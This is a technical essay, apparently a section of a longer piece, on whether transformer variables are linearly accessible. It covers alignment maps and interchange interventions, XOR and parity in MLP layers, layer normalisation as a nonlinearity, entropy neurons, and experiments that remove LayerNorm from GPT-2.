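A linear alignment map can handle the angle and the character count if it assigns them enough dimensions. The angle needs two. For the count, a linear edit to six dimensions was enough to change the model's behaviour. Choosing the number of dimensions by how well a probe works is risky. The probe for the count was nearly perfect, but Gurnee and colleagues say that starting with one-dimensional regression probes was one reason their first attempts went badly.

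With the earlier activation (z, z²), an intervention can fail even though the variable is linearly accessible and the head first applies a matrix to the activation. Suppose position s holds the number k as (k, k²), and a head's query for the number i is (2i, −1). The score is 2ik − k², which equals i² − (i − k)², so the key with k = i scores highest. For a query of 1, a position holding 1 scores 1, and a position holding 3 should score 6 − 9 = −3. Now suppose a researcher tries to change a position from 1 to 3 by replacing only the first coordinate, which a linear probe reads perfectly. The position becomes (3, 1) and scores 6 − 1 = 5, so the head attends to it instead of to the position that holds 1.

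Swapping the whole subspace can copy more than the intended variable. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length of the activation's projection onto the count subspace as the model's confidence in the count, so a linear swap of the subspace copies the confidence along with the count. The length also affects attention. In the angle example, doubling the length of the query raises the ratio of the attention weights from 148 to about 22,000. Separating the count from the confidence requires a nonlinear map, such as a change to polar coordinates, which represent angle and length separately.

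A harder case is an algorithm whose variable is whether two bits match. Suppose one position holds a bit a and another holds a bit b, each encoded as 1 or −1, and the head computes ab as its score. The score is 1 when the bits match. Direct calculation shows that no one-dimensional linear swap on (a, b) gives the right match in every case. Swapping both dimensions does, but only by copying both bits. A nonlinear map with coordinates a and ab can swap the match while leaving a unchanged, and it would score an IIA of 100%.

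But no component has compared the two bits at that point; the head does that next. The nonlinear map therefore finds the variable one step before the network computes it, whereas a linear map finds it in the head's output, which is the more sensible answer here.

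## MLP layers: what one hidden layer can extract

If the two bits sit at the same position, the network does not need attention to compare them, because the MLP layer can do it. In GPT-2 the layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where f is GELU, applied separately to each of the 3,072 numbers. Written neuron by neuron, this is

MLP(x) = Σ_i o_i f(w_i · x + b_i) + b_out

Here w_i is row i of the input matrix, and o_i is column i of the output matrix, the fixed direction along which neuron i writes.

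Each neuron depends on only one dot product with x, but a sum of neurons is much less limited. A later reader that takes the dot product of the layer's output with a vector r gets

r · MLP(x) = Σ_i (r · o_i) f(w_i · x + b_i) + constant

This is a weighted sum of up to 3,072 curves, each a function of the input along its own direction, and the weights can be positive or negative. So the layer makes a variable linearly accessible whenever some such sum matches it.

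Many recent models, including Llama 3, have a gated MLP layer instead, usually called SwiGLU:

MLP(x) = W_out (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_in x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU(z) is zσ(z), the function that Huben and Morris built from an attention head. Each gated neuron computes two dot products, u and v, and outputs SiLU(u) · v.

A single gated neuron can detect an exclusive-or, unlike the neurons in the earlier argument. If two bits u and v are encoded as 1 or −1, a neuron that computes SiLU(u)·v outputs 0.73 for (1, 1) and 0.27 for (−1, −1), but −0.73 for (1, −1) and −0.27 for (−1, 1). Its output is positive when the bits agree and negative when they differ. Two gated neurons can multiply exactly. Since SiLU(u) − SiLU(−u) = u, a neuron with readings u and v and another with readings −u and −v add up to uv. A gated layer can therefore multiply any two linear readings of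 the same position, much as an attention score multiplies readings of two positions.

### Exclusive-or, parity and length

Ungated neurons need to cooperate to do this. The recipe for the exclusive-or given earlier uses two ReLU neurons, and it works on all four inputs:

| p | q | ReLU(p + q) | ReLU(p + q − 1) | first − 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
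| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The layer can write the exclusive-or along any direction, making it linearly accessible to later layers. GPT-2 uses GELU rather than ReLU, but multiplying the neurons' input weights and constants by 10 and dividing their output weights by 10 makes the difference negligible here.

The parity of k bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so the exclusive-or is the case k = 2. Let s be the number of ones. The following sum uses k neurons, with thresholds from 0 to k − 1:

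ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − … ± 2 ReLU(s − k + 1)

One hidden layer of k ReLU neurons can compute the parity of k bits. If s is the sum of the bits, the output is ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − …, with k terms. This function rises by 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, falls by 1 as s goes from 1 to 2, and keeps alternating. With four bits, of which three are 1, it gives 3 − 4 + 2 − 0 = 1. If all four are 1, it gives 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. There are 2ᵏ possible inputs, but k neurons are enough because parity depends on the bits only through their sum.

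A third kind of code stores a number as the length of a vector that can point in any direction. Some small recurrent networks learn to store values by magnitude. Suppose the vector has two dimensions and its length is 1, 2 or 3. A linear probe cannot recover the length, because the vectors of each length average to zero over all directions, so any linear score has the same average for all three lengths.

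Twenty-four ReLU neurons can detect when a two-dimensional vector has length about 2. Twelve of them have weight vectors of length 1, spaced 30 degrees apart, and a bias of −1. The other twelve have the same weight vectors and a bias of −2. The network outputs the first group's total minus 2.9 times the second group's total.

- For a vector of length 1, no dot product exceeds 1, so no neuron is active and the result is 0.
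- For length 2, only neurons with threshold 1 are active, and the result is between 2.46 and 2.69, depending on the direction.
- For length 3, both groups are active and nearly cancel, leaving a result within 0.18 of zero.

Dividing by 2.6 gives a score of about 1 for length 2 and about 0 for the other lengths, whatever the direction. Fewer neurons are needed if they are gated. A gated neuron can multiply a coordinate by itself, so four of them compute the squared length exactly.

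### What the universal approximation theorem leaves out

The universal approximation theorem is the general result behind these constructions. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance greater than zero, some layer with finitely many neurons has a weighted sum of outputs that stays within the tolerance of the function everywhere in the region. This holds for ReLU, GELU and nearly every other activation function that is not a polynomial. *Passive nonlinear dendritic interactions as a general computational resource* (2019), a paper on networks of spiking neurons, cites Hornik and colleagues (1989) for the result and includes the condition that the variables must feed into the same neurons. If some neurons read only p and the rest read only q, the layer's output is a function of p plus a function of q, which cannot equal the exclusive-or.

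The theorem shows that a wide enough layer can extract any variable that depends continuously on the activation, so step 3 of the readout argument does not hold in principle. But the theorem gives no bound on how many neurons this takes. For functions of bits, one general method is a lookup table, in which each ReLU neuron responds to a single pattern. For example, ReLU(p₁ − p₂ + p₃ − 1) is 1 on the pattern 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the other seven. The layer needs one neuron for each pattern where the function is 1, or where it is 0 if those are fewer. With this method, 3,072 neurons are enough for any function of 12 bits, which needs at most 2,048, but not for every function of 13 bits, which can need 4,096. Parity needs far fewer because it has a simple structure. Whether a layer can read a particular nonlinear code with few neurons depends on that kind of structure, which the theorem does not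 cover.

Precision is also a problem. If 100 bits are all 1, the terms in the parity sum are as large as 198 and have to cancel to exactly 0. A random error of 1% in each neuron's output would typically produce a total error above 10, when the right answer is 0 or 1.

The theorem also assumes that the layer receives a clean input, but features in superposition interfere with each other. Suppose each bit is read with a random error of about 0.1. This hardly affects the exclusive-or of two bits, but for the parity of 25 bits the error in s is typically 0.5, so the answer is wrong about a third of the time.

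The MLP layer receives the sum of the residual stream and all the heads' outputs. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) points out that the layer therefore has no access to the individual heads' outputs. If one head writes p and another writes q along the same direction, the MLP receives only p + q. It can compute the exclusive-or of p and q from this sum, but it cannot recover p, however many neurons it has.

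How much nonlinear extraction trained MLP layers do has to be measured. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) records a block's input and output for each token in a body of text, finds the linear map that best predicts the output, and then fits a small number of product terms to whatever the linear map misses. It concludes that how well a linear map can replace a block is learned in training and does not follow from the architecture. However, a block could be almost linear on average and still do something important and nonlinear on a few tokens.

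*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies small transformers trained on the paths of walkers moving on a grid. After the attention layer, linear probes recover simple geometric features, namely the walker's coordinates divided by the number of steps and the logarithm of the number of steps. After the MLP layer, a further quantity, the effective field, can be decoded linearly almost perfectly. This is what we would expect if attention collects the simple features and the MLP combines them.

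### A transformer with an MLP in place of its unembedding

Saurez and colleagues showed more directly that training can produce activations only a nonlinear reader can use. They replaced the final linear step of a two-layer transformer with an MLP classifier and trained the model on division modulo 97. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. They also trained a linear probe on the same activations, without letting the probe influence the transformer.

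The MLP classifier reached about 95% validation accuracy. The linear probe reached about 20%, and guessing would get about 1%. The network's embeddings of the numbers had no circular arrangement and looked like scattered points.

In some runs, though, the network did arrange the numbers in a circle, which Saurez and colleagues call Fourier structure, and the linear probe also succeeded in exactly those runs. A circle would help because each possible answer can have its own angle. If the activation is the point at the correct answer's angle, a linear layer can pick out the answer by dot products, as the attention head did in the earlier example with angles.

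Saurez and colleagues take the experiment as support for their theorem, because the linear structure was no longer universal once the linear output layer was removed. For step 3, the more important result is that gradient descent found a solution that a linear probe could not read, although only the lack of a linear output layer favored such a solution. The paper does not give the number of runs or the width of the classifier, so it is hard to know how common such solutions are or how many hidden units they need.

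The result is somewhat relevant to ordinary transformers because the last block of GPT-2 ends with an MLP layer followed by the unembedding, which together closely resemble an MLP classifier. So the answer need not be linearly accessible in the activation just before the last MLP layer, or in earlier layers.

However, two differences from a plain MLP classifier make nonlinear codes less likely inside a transformer. First, the residual stream carries the activation past the MLP layer as well as through it, so the unembedding also reads the activation directly, and training rewards any part of the answer that is already linearly readable. Second, an activation in the middle of the network is read by many components, rather than by a single classifier extracting a single answer. These components include attention heads, which, as we saw, copy only linearly.

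Saurez and colleagues' probe for the quotient may have failed because the network had not computed the quotient yet. The activations might have held the two numbers to be divided in linear form, leaving the division to the classifier. In that case, there was no nonlinear code for the quotient to find.

### Held in the stream or computed by the MLP

The same problem comes up with the two bits. Before the MLP layer the activation is (p, q), and after it there is a direction for the exclusive-or. With the same arithmetic, we could say that the MLP decoded the exclusive-or from a nonlinear code in the stream, or that it computed the exclusive-or from the p and q in the stream. But if the MLP computed it, an alignment map that finds the exclusive-or *before* the MLP layer has done that computation itself.

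Neuroscientists often settle such cases by asking whether the information is explicit. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) calls information explicit if downstream neurons can read it out directly, and treats linear decodability as a sign of this. By this standard, (p, q) represents p and q but not their exclusive-or. The best argument for requiring explicitness is that otherwise the embeddings of a prompt would already represent the model's answer. The words of the prompt determine that answer, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could find it in the embeddings before the model has computed anything.

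The strongest reply is that what counts as explicit depends on the reader. If two bits are coded as 1 and −1, one gated neuron in a model like Llama 3 can separate the cases where they agree from those where they differ, while one GELU neuron cannot with any useful margin. The same activation would then represent the exclusive-or in one model but not in the other. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Use and usability* that a "usable format" is always relative to what the decoder can do. They compare it with an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its contents only to someone with the key.

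The length code strengthens this reply. With the exclusive-or, we can still say that the stream holds p and q, but when a number is stored as the length of a vector, the vector's two coordinates may not correspond to anything in the task. If we insist that the MLP computes the number from the coordinates, we have to say that the stream does not represent the number at all, even though an earlier layer wrote it there and a later layer uses it.

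Explicit information can also go unused. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The digit can be found by dividing N by Bᴰ, rounding down, and taking the remainder after dividing by B. At the token for D, linear probes predicted the quotient N/Bᴰ very well (an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect), but this does not show that the model follows these steps.

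They then tested this by replacing the keys and values that the output positions read from that token, at every layer, with those from a different input. If the other input differed only in N or only in B, the model always kept its original answer. If it differed only in D, the model switched to the other input's answer 99.84% of the time. So the output positions were reading D from that token but not the quotient, which would have changed with N and B. The quotient might still matter through another route, but a search for the important connections found that N, B and D mostly travel separately to the output positions. Probes could already decode these quantities to a substantial degree before training, which suggests that much of what is explicit in a network is accidental.

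This may well be true of the exclusive-or in language models. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a LessWrong post, reports that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could recover the exclusive-or of features that there is no apparent reason for the model to combine, such as whether a statement is labelled "Alice" and whether it contains "not". One commenter suggests that this is a by-product of interference. If some heads or neurons handle both features, they write each feature slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can pick up the difference. The finding may also not be general. Someone who tried something similar on another model got over 90% on the individual features but at most 75% on their exclusive-or. A probe that detects "at least one of the two" already gets 75%, because it is right in three of the four cases.

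The rival view ties representation to what later computation depends on. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. They suggest that a part of a network can get its content from the algorithm variable it matches. On this view, if using a nonlinear map to swap the value of the exclusive-or changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts, the stream represents the exclusive-or, whether or not a linear probe can find it.

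The main objection is that we cannot change the exclusive-or in the activation (p, q) without changing p or q. If we make p or q wrong about the input text, their exclusive-or may be wrong too, but it cannot be wrong while both bits are right. So before the MLP, no experiment can separate dependence on the exclusive-or from dependence on p and q. Once the MLP has written the exclusive-or along its own direction, we can set that direction to 0 while p is 1 and q is 0, and see whether later layers depend on the direction or on p and q.

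Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a circuit that raises a similar worry. It checks whether two pairs of bits have the same relation, as in the task on which DAS was tested, but it stores only whether the first pair matches and the final answer. These two values determine whether the second pair matches, but the circuit doesn't store that itself. Geiger et al. show that one can still translate the circuit into an algorithm that has a variable for the second pair, but intervening on this variable means rewiring the circuit. For example, setting it to "match" means making the final answer copy the result for the first pair.

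They accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation correctly predicts what every intervention does. But they grant that we might not want to explain the circuit's success by saying that it represents whether the second pair matches. They respond that a system can implement an algorithm without being well explained by it. A good explanation should predict behaviour on untested inputs, and it is unlikely to do so if the map is too foreign to how the system works.

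This seems to me the best defence of the use-based view, because it gives the two descriptions different consequences. Suppose a map assigns one coordinate to p and another to the exclusive-or. Swapping the exclusive-or while holding p fixed amounts to flipping q. On the original task, this produces the right answers and an IIA of 100%. But if a head elsewhere in the network copies q for some other purpose, the swap changes that copy too. An algorithm with variables only for p and the exclusive-or does not predict this change, and a test that includes inputs where the output depends on the copy would reveal the mismatch. For the length code, a nonlinear swap that changes the length and keeps the direction would pass the same kind of test, provided that later layers read the two separately.

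## Layer normalisation before every read

The formulas for attention and MLP layers above left out the normalisation before each read. If x is the residual stream vector at one position and d its number of dimensions, the two common versions are:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r

Here μ is the mean of the d numbers in x, σ is their standard deviation, and r is the square root of the mean of their squares. The vectors γ and β are learned and are the same for every token. In practice, a small constant under the square root prevents division by zero. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, and the Llama models use RMSNorm.

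Each block then runs in two steps:

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(Norm(x))

After the last block, the token scores are W_U Norm(x). GPT-2 small therefore normalises 25 times, twice in each of its 12 blocks and once before the unembedding. Every reader receives Norm(x), but *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out that this design never normalises the stream itself and that its length grows with depth. A variable that one layer writes at a fixed size therefore makes up a smaller share of the vector that a much later reader receives.

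Most of LayerNorm is harmless to the readout argument. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by γ and adding β are linear operations apart from a constant, so one can fold them into the reader's own weights. Only the division is nonlinear. After folding, the input to an MLP neuron is

(w · x)/σ + b

where σ is the same for all neurons in the layer and depends on the whole vector x. Step 2 of the readout argument treats each number that enters a reader as a dot product with the residual stream. In fact it is a dot product divided by a number to which every part of the stream contributes.

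### Length and direction

Doubling x leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged, so no later reader can recover a variable encoded only in the vector's overall length. Under LayerNorm, the same holds for the length after subtracting the mean. In the code from the previous section, a two-dimensional vector has length 1, 2 or 3 and can point in any direction. If those two dimensions were the whole stream, normalisation would map all three lengths onto the same circle, and an MLP layer of any width could not distinguish them.

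A real residual stream also contains other information. Suppose a third coordinate always equals 10. After RMSNorm, the lengths 1, 2 and 3 in the first two coordinates become 0.17, 0.34 and 0.50, which keeps their ratios almost unchanged. If the third coordinate is 1 instead, the lengths become 1.22, 1.55 and 1.64, which are still in order but proportionally closer together.

Normalisation also changes the fixed coordinate. Suppose the first of two coordinates holds a variable a and the second always holds 1. RMSNorm leaves (1, 1) unchanged but turns (3, 1) into about (1.34, 0.45), so the second coordinate, which carried no information before, now depends on a. In general it becomes √2/√(a² + 1), which is largest at a = 0 and falls off on both sides. A matrix applied after normalisation can therefore read this nonlinear function of a.

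This is enough to compute the exclusive-or of two bits p and q. Let a = p − q, which is 0 when the bits agree and 1 or −1 when they differ. After normalisation the second coordinate is 1.41 when the bits agree and 1 when they differ, so a single dot product with a threshold can tell the two cases apart.

As shown earlier, a single ReLU neuron cannot detect the exclusive-or of two bits, and a head with frozen attention weights cannot compute it. Both results assume that the reader receives x itself. If the stream is (p, q, 1) and the network applies RMSNorm first, a reader with weights (1, 1, 2.73) gets 4.73 when the bits agree and 4.57 when they differ. This gap is small, and it would shrink further in a stream of 768 dimensions, where two bits hardly change the length. It also depends on how the bits are coded. If they are coded as 1 and −1, all four vectors have the same length, so normalisation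 multiplies them all by the same number and a linear reader still cannot compute the exclusive-or.

### What normalisation can classify without any other nonlinearity

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, study networks that alternate linear layers with LayerNorm and have no activation functions. They solve exclusive-or in essentially the way just described. They rotate the four points by 45 degrees so that the first coordinate is proportional to p − q, set the second coordinate to 0.5, and normalise each point to the unit circle. They then keep only the second coordinate, which is 1 when the bits agree and 0.58 when they differ.

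They then prove a general result. For any m different points with any labels, there is a network of this kind with only three neurons per layer that labels every point correctly, using a number of LayerNorm steps proportional to m. For two labels the proof works by merging points:

1. Project all the points onto a line, keeping different points apart.
2. Take the leftmost point and the next point to its right that has the same label.
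3. Shift the line so that zero lies halfway between these two, and give every point a second coordinate equal to half the distance between them.
4. Normalise. The two chosen points are mirror images, so they land at the same height on the circle.
5. Keep only the height, which merges them, and repeat until one point remains for each label.

Other points can merge in step 5 only if they are also mirror images of each other. Such a pair must lie between the two chosen points. With only two labels, both points in the pair must have the label that the chosen points don't have, so merging them does no harm. Each round removes at least one point, so m − 2 rounds are enough. With three or more labels, two points between the chosen pair could have different labels, so Ni and colleagues add a step to keep them from merging. The network then needs at most 2m LayerNorm steps.

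The proof constructs the weights from the points, so it doesn't show that training would find them. The depth also has to grow with the amount of data. A related bound guarantees that a three-neuron network with L normalisations can produce every possible labelling of some set of L + 2 points. With GPT-2 small's 25 normalisations, that would be 27 points, but GPT-2 does not chain its normalisations in this way. Ni and colleagues call their capacity results very loose.

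Their experiments show that networks trained by gradient descent can use this nonlinearity too. They assigned random labels to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and measured what share of the training images a network could memorise. A linear classifier reached 18.5%, while networks with 256 neurons per layer and LayerNorm as their only nonlinearity reached up to 55.9%. On handwritten digits the gain was much smaller, from 15.4% to 19.4%, and shallow networks showed no gain.

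They also took a ResNet, an image network, and removed all its activation functions. Trained on the real CIFAR-10 labels, it reached 62.9% test accuracy with LayerNorm and 39.3% with batch normalisation, which rescales using statistics of the training data and is linear once training ends. Without any normalisation it did no better than guessing. Splitting the channels into groups and normalising each group separately raised accuracy to 86.7%.

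Normalisation was the only nonlinearity in these networks. A transformer also has activation functions and the attention softmax, so we need to look at trained language models to see whether they use normalisation for anything.

### Neurons that write where the unembedding barely reads

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found one clear use of layer normalisation. A few neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, which other researchers had named entropy neurons, have unusually large output weights but barely change tokens' scores relative to one another. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights, so they should persist only if they help.

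The unembedding matrix explains this. Stolfo and colleagues decomposed it into independent directions and measured how strongly it responds to each. They found that, although the matrix has more than enough rows to respond to every direction in the stream, its response drops to almost nothing from about the 755th direction on. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into these last dozen or so directions.

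What they write still counts towards the length of the vector, and the final LayerNorm divides by that length. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, the unembedding reads only the first, and the favoured token's score exceeds its only rival's by three times the normalised first coordinate. When the stream is (3, 1), the gap is 4.0 and the favoured token has a probability of 98%. If a neuron then adds 4 to the second coordinate, the stream becomes (3, 5), the gap shrinks to 2.2 and the probability falls to 90%, although the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

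To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text, once normally and once with the LayerNorm scale frozen at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the scale did not significantly change the effect on loss. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all. The scale accounts for about 80% of the effect of such neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

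One of these neurons slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Its role is clearest on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues fed GPT-2 small a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row. On the second pass, attention heads that copy what followed a token's earlier occurrence make the model very confident. Holding the neuron at its average level from the first pass cut the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, by up to 70%. Disabling the copying heads lowered the neuron's activation, so the neuron seems to respond to them.

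### Why unread directions can still matter

The weakest version of the readout argument was that a change which every later matrix sends to zero cannot affect the output. This is false once normalisation is included. Let n be a change in the null space of the unembedding, so that W_U(x + n) = W_U x. With RMSNorm, and γ folded into W_U, the token scores after the change are

W_U x / r(x + n)

The numerator is unchanged but the denominator has grown, so every score shrinks by the same factor. Any earlier reader's readings of *all* variables also shrink when another component writes a long vector into directions the reader does not read.

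The corrected statement must also require that the change leave the scale the same. If part of x lies in the null space, rotating that part within the null space does not affect the network's later computation, but changing its length can. A linear alignment map can set the null space aside as unused or treat all of it as one variable, but it has no coordinate for the length alone.

This matters more for larger changes. A change perpendicular to x and a tenth as long makes the vector only 0.5% longer, while one as long as x makes it 41% longer. This would explain why entropy neurons need such large weights.

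Normalisation also affects interchange interventions. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 1) and a researcher swaps the first coordinate for 1. The second coordinate stays at 1 in the stream, but the value later layers read for it rises from 0.45 to 1. A swap that changes only the target variable in the stream can therefore still change how strongly later layers respond to the other variables.

Apart from a constant, the difference between two token scores is a linear term divided by the scale, so researchers can measure their effects separately. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes via a context-invariant mechanism* (2026) uses this to split a change in a model's log-odds into one factor for what the layers wrote and another for the change in scale.

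### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

If trained models relied heavily on this nonlinearity, removing it should make their predictions much worse. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made the operation linear by replacing σ with a constant, its average over some sample text. When he did this everywhere at once, GPT-2 small broke and did not recover. Its loss (the average negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct next token) is normally about 3. After the change, the loss stayed far above 20 or became undefined. But when he replaced σ in one normalisation at a time and kept training the model in between, it recovered.

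After about 500 million tokens of training, the model without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.00 on web text, compared with 2.97 for a copy fine-tuned with LayerNorm. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, it scored 29.5% and the copy scored 30.0%. On the Pile, another text collection, its loss was 0.05 higher than the copy's. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. This drop in performance is noticeable, but small for removing a nonlinear step before every read.

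Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, replaced the one-at-a-time schedule with a single gate that gradually blends every chosen normalisation into a fixed linear rescaling. They also compared removing all of them with removing only the internal ones, meaning all except the one before the unembedding. The losses on web text, all after fine-tuning, are:

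| GPT-2 size | With LayerNorm | All removed (Baroni and colleagues) | Only internal removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) | All removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

On the Pile, Baroni and colleagues' XL model had a median loss only slightly worse than the original's (1.09 against 1.01), but its mean loss was 130, compared with 2.4. They attribute the high mean to extreme overconfidence on a very small number of sequences. Kanavalau and colleagues' XL models did not have this problem; their mean losses were 2.53 and 2.65. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap on ordinary inputs, which Baroni and colleagues take as a sign that LayerNorm gives a small but lasting benefit.

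At least part of that benefit seems to come from controlling confidence. When LayerNorm was removed from GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the model's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three entropy neurons before and after the removal. Fixing any of them at its average value hurt the original model but made no difference to the model without LayerNorm, as expected if these neurons act only through the scale.

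Kanavalau and colleagues give a reason why the last normalisation is special. With it in place, lengthening the final vector does not change the loss. Without it, doubling the vector doubles every score, which makes the model more confident and lowers the loss whenever its top choice is correct. When they removed it in their experiments, the scores grew rapidly unless they added a penalty that held the vector's length near a target.

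They also trained small transformers of 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories, gradually removing normalisation during training. Removing the internal normalisations raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%, and removing the last one too raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%.

So GPT-2 can do almost everything it does with readers that are linear up to their activation functions and softmax. Heimersheim concludes that the usual treatment of the scale as a constant probably hides little of importance. He notes that the scale varies little between texts, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) provides some independent support. It compares linear probes for grammatical structure on the raw stream and on its normalised version. The best scores were almost identical (0.776 and 0.774), and clear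 differences appeared only in the deepest layers, where the stream's length grows sharply.

But a model that learns to work without LayerNorm may have changed how it works, and the original model, with its weights unchanged, fails when the scale is frozen everywhere. Baroni and colleagues also found that the scale matters in the original even for a single component. They estimated how much each attention head in GPT-2 small contributes directly to the correct token's score, treating the final scale as constant, and compared this with the effect of removing the head's output. The estimates were off by 49% of the true effect on average, while the error was zero in the model without LayerNorm.

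The removal results also cover only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Kanavalau and colleagues note that they have not tested the extreme activation values that occur in modern large models, where a fixed scale would be most likely to fail.

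## Decoding spread over several layers

A transformer can decode a nonlinear code in an earlier layer than the one that uses the result. Suppose the stream holds two bits p and q, and a head in layer 6 has to copy their exclusive-or to another position. The head cannot extract the exclusive-or from (p, q), because it copies only linearly. But the MLP in layer 4 can compute it with two neurons and write it along its own direction, and the head's value matrix can then pass it on. The MLP and the head both read the stream through a matrix, yet the network uses a variable that had no linear readout in the stream entering layer 4.

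### Linear by the time a layer uses it

A defender of linear maps can reasonably reply that the exclusive-or is linearly accessible by the time the head reads it. A researcher who runs DAS at every layer will fail before layer 4 and succeed after it. On this view, step 3 need only be corrected to say that a component can use a variable only if the variable is linearly accessible at that component's input, so that is where to look for the alignment.

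This reply handles many of the earlier examples, but it means that a low IIA at layer 3 shows only that the variable cannot be found there with a linear map, not that layer 3 lacks it.

The corrected claim is also false, because an MLP layer can decode a variable and use it within its own hidden layer. Take the length code from the MLP section, in which an earlier layer has written a two-dimensional vector of length 1, 2 or 3 that points in a random direction. The stream also holds a bit r. Let g be 1 if the length is 2 and 0 otherwise, and suppose the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of g and r is 1. That answer equals r + g − 2gr, which one hidden layer can compute:

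- The 24 ReLU neurons described earlier compute g to within a few percent.
- Another 24 have the same weights but add 3r − 3 to their inputs. They stay silent when r = 0 and repeat the computation when r = 1, so they compute gr.
- One more neuron copies r.

The layer writes only the combined answer to the stream. If r is 1 half of the time at every length, the best linear probe for g after this layer explains essentially none of g's variance. The vector's coordinates don't help, because each length occurs in all directions. The answer doesn't help either, because it equals g when r = 0 and 1 − g when r = 1. So a later layer used the length that an earlier layer wrote, although g was never linearly accessible in the stream.

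The defender can still look for g in the hidden layer, where it is a weighted sum of neuron activations that a linear map could find. This fails for a simpler answer that is 1 only when both g and r are 1. The layer then needs only the 24 neurons that are silent when r = 0, so when r = 0 nothing in the hidden layer depends on the length. Changing the length in the stream still changes the answer just as it would in an algorithm with the variable g, even though one could say that such a layer never computes g.

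These are hand-built networks. Whether training produces anything similar depends partly on what a network would gain from nonlinear codes.

### How many dimensions linear reading costs

One possible gain is storage, and the bounds proved by Garg and colleagues put a number on it. With at most k of m features active at once and values between −1 and 1, the decoder must recover every feature to within a fixed error ε on every input:

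| Decoder | Dimensions | For k = 10, m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any algorithm | k log(m/k) suffice | 115 |
| Linear | at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 |
| Linear | k² log m suffice | 1,380 |

The last column uses natural logarithms and leaves out the constants, which can be large. Working through their proof for an error of 0.5 gives about 22,000 dimensions in the last row.

That proof uses random directions and reads each feature with its own direction. Every other active feature adds interference proportional to the dot product of its direction with the one being read. If every dot product is below ε/k, the total interference stays below ε. Dot products between random directions shrink only as one over the square root of the dimension, so the required dimension grows as k².

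Could cleverly chosen directions and probes do much better? The lower bound shows that they can't:

1. Make an m × m table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table's rank is at most d, because the probes and the features live in d dimensions.
2. By a theorem of Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere has a high rank. So if d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
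3. Link all such pairs in a graph. Turán's theorem, which limits how many links a graph can have without containing a large fully linked group, then implies that some probe responds this strongly to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. Switch on those k features together, and the probe's reading is off by more than ε.

The argument extends to a single neuron with an increasing activation function, which amounts to a linear score with a threshold. Garg and colleagues prove that even this looser readout needs on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions for binary features. They leave open what a two-layer network could decode.

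They also show that linear reading can work even when all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction and each is nearly perpendicular to its own probe. In such a network, an orthogonal swap along a probe's direction would set the reading correctly while moving the activation almost perpendicular to the feature's representation vector. But if neither probes nor representation vectors can be longer than 1, a feature's probe and representation must nearly coincide.

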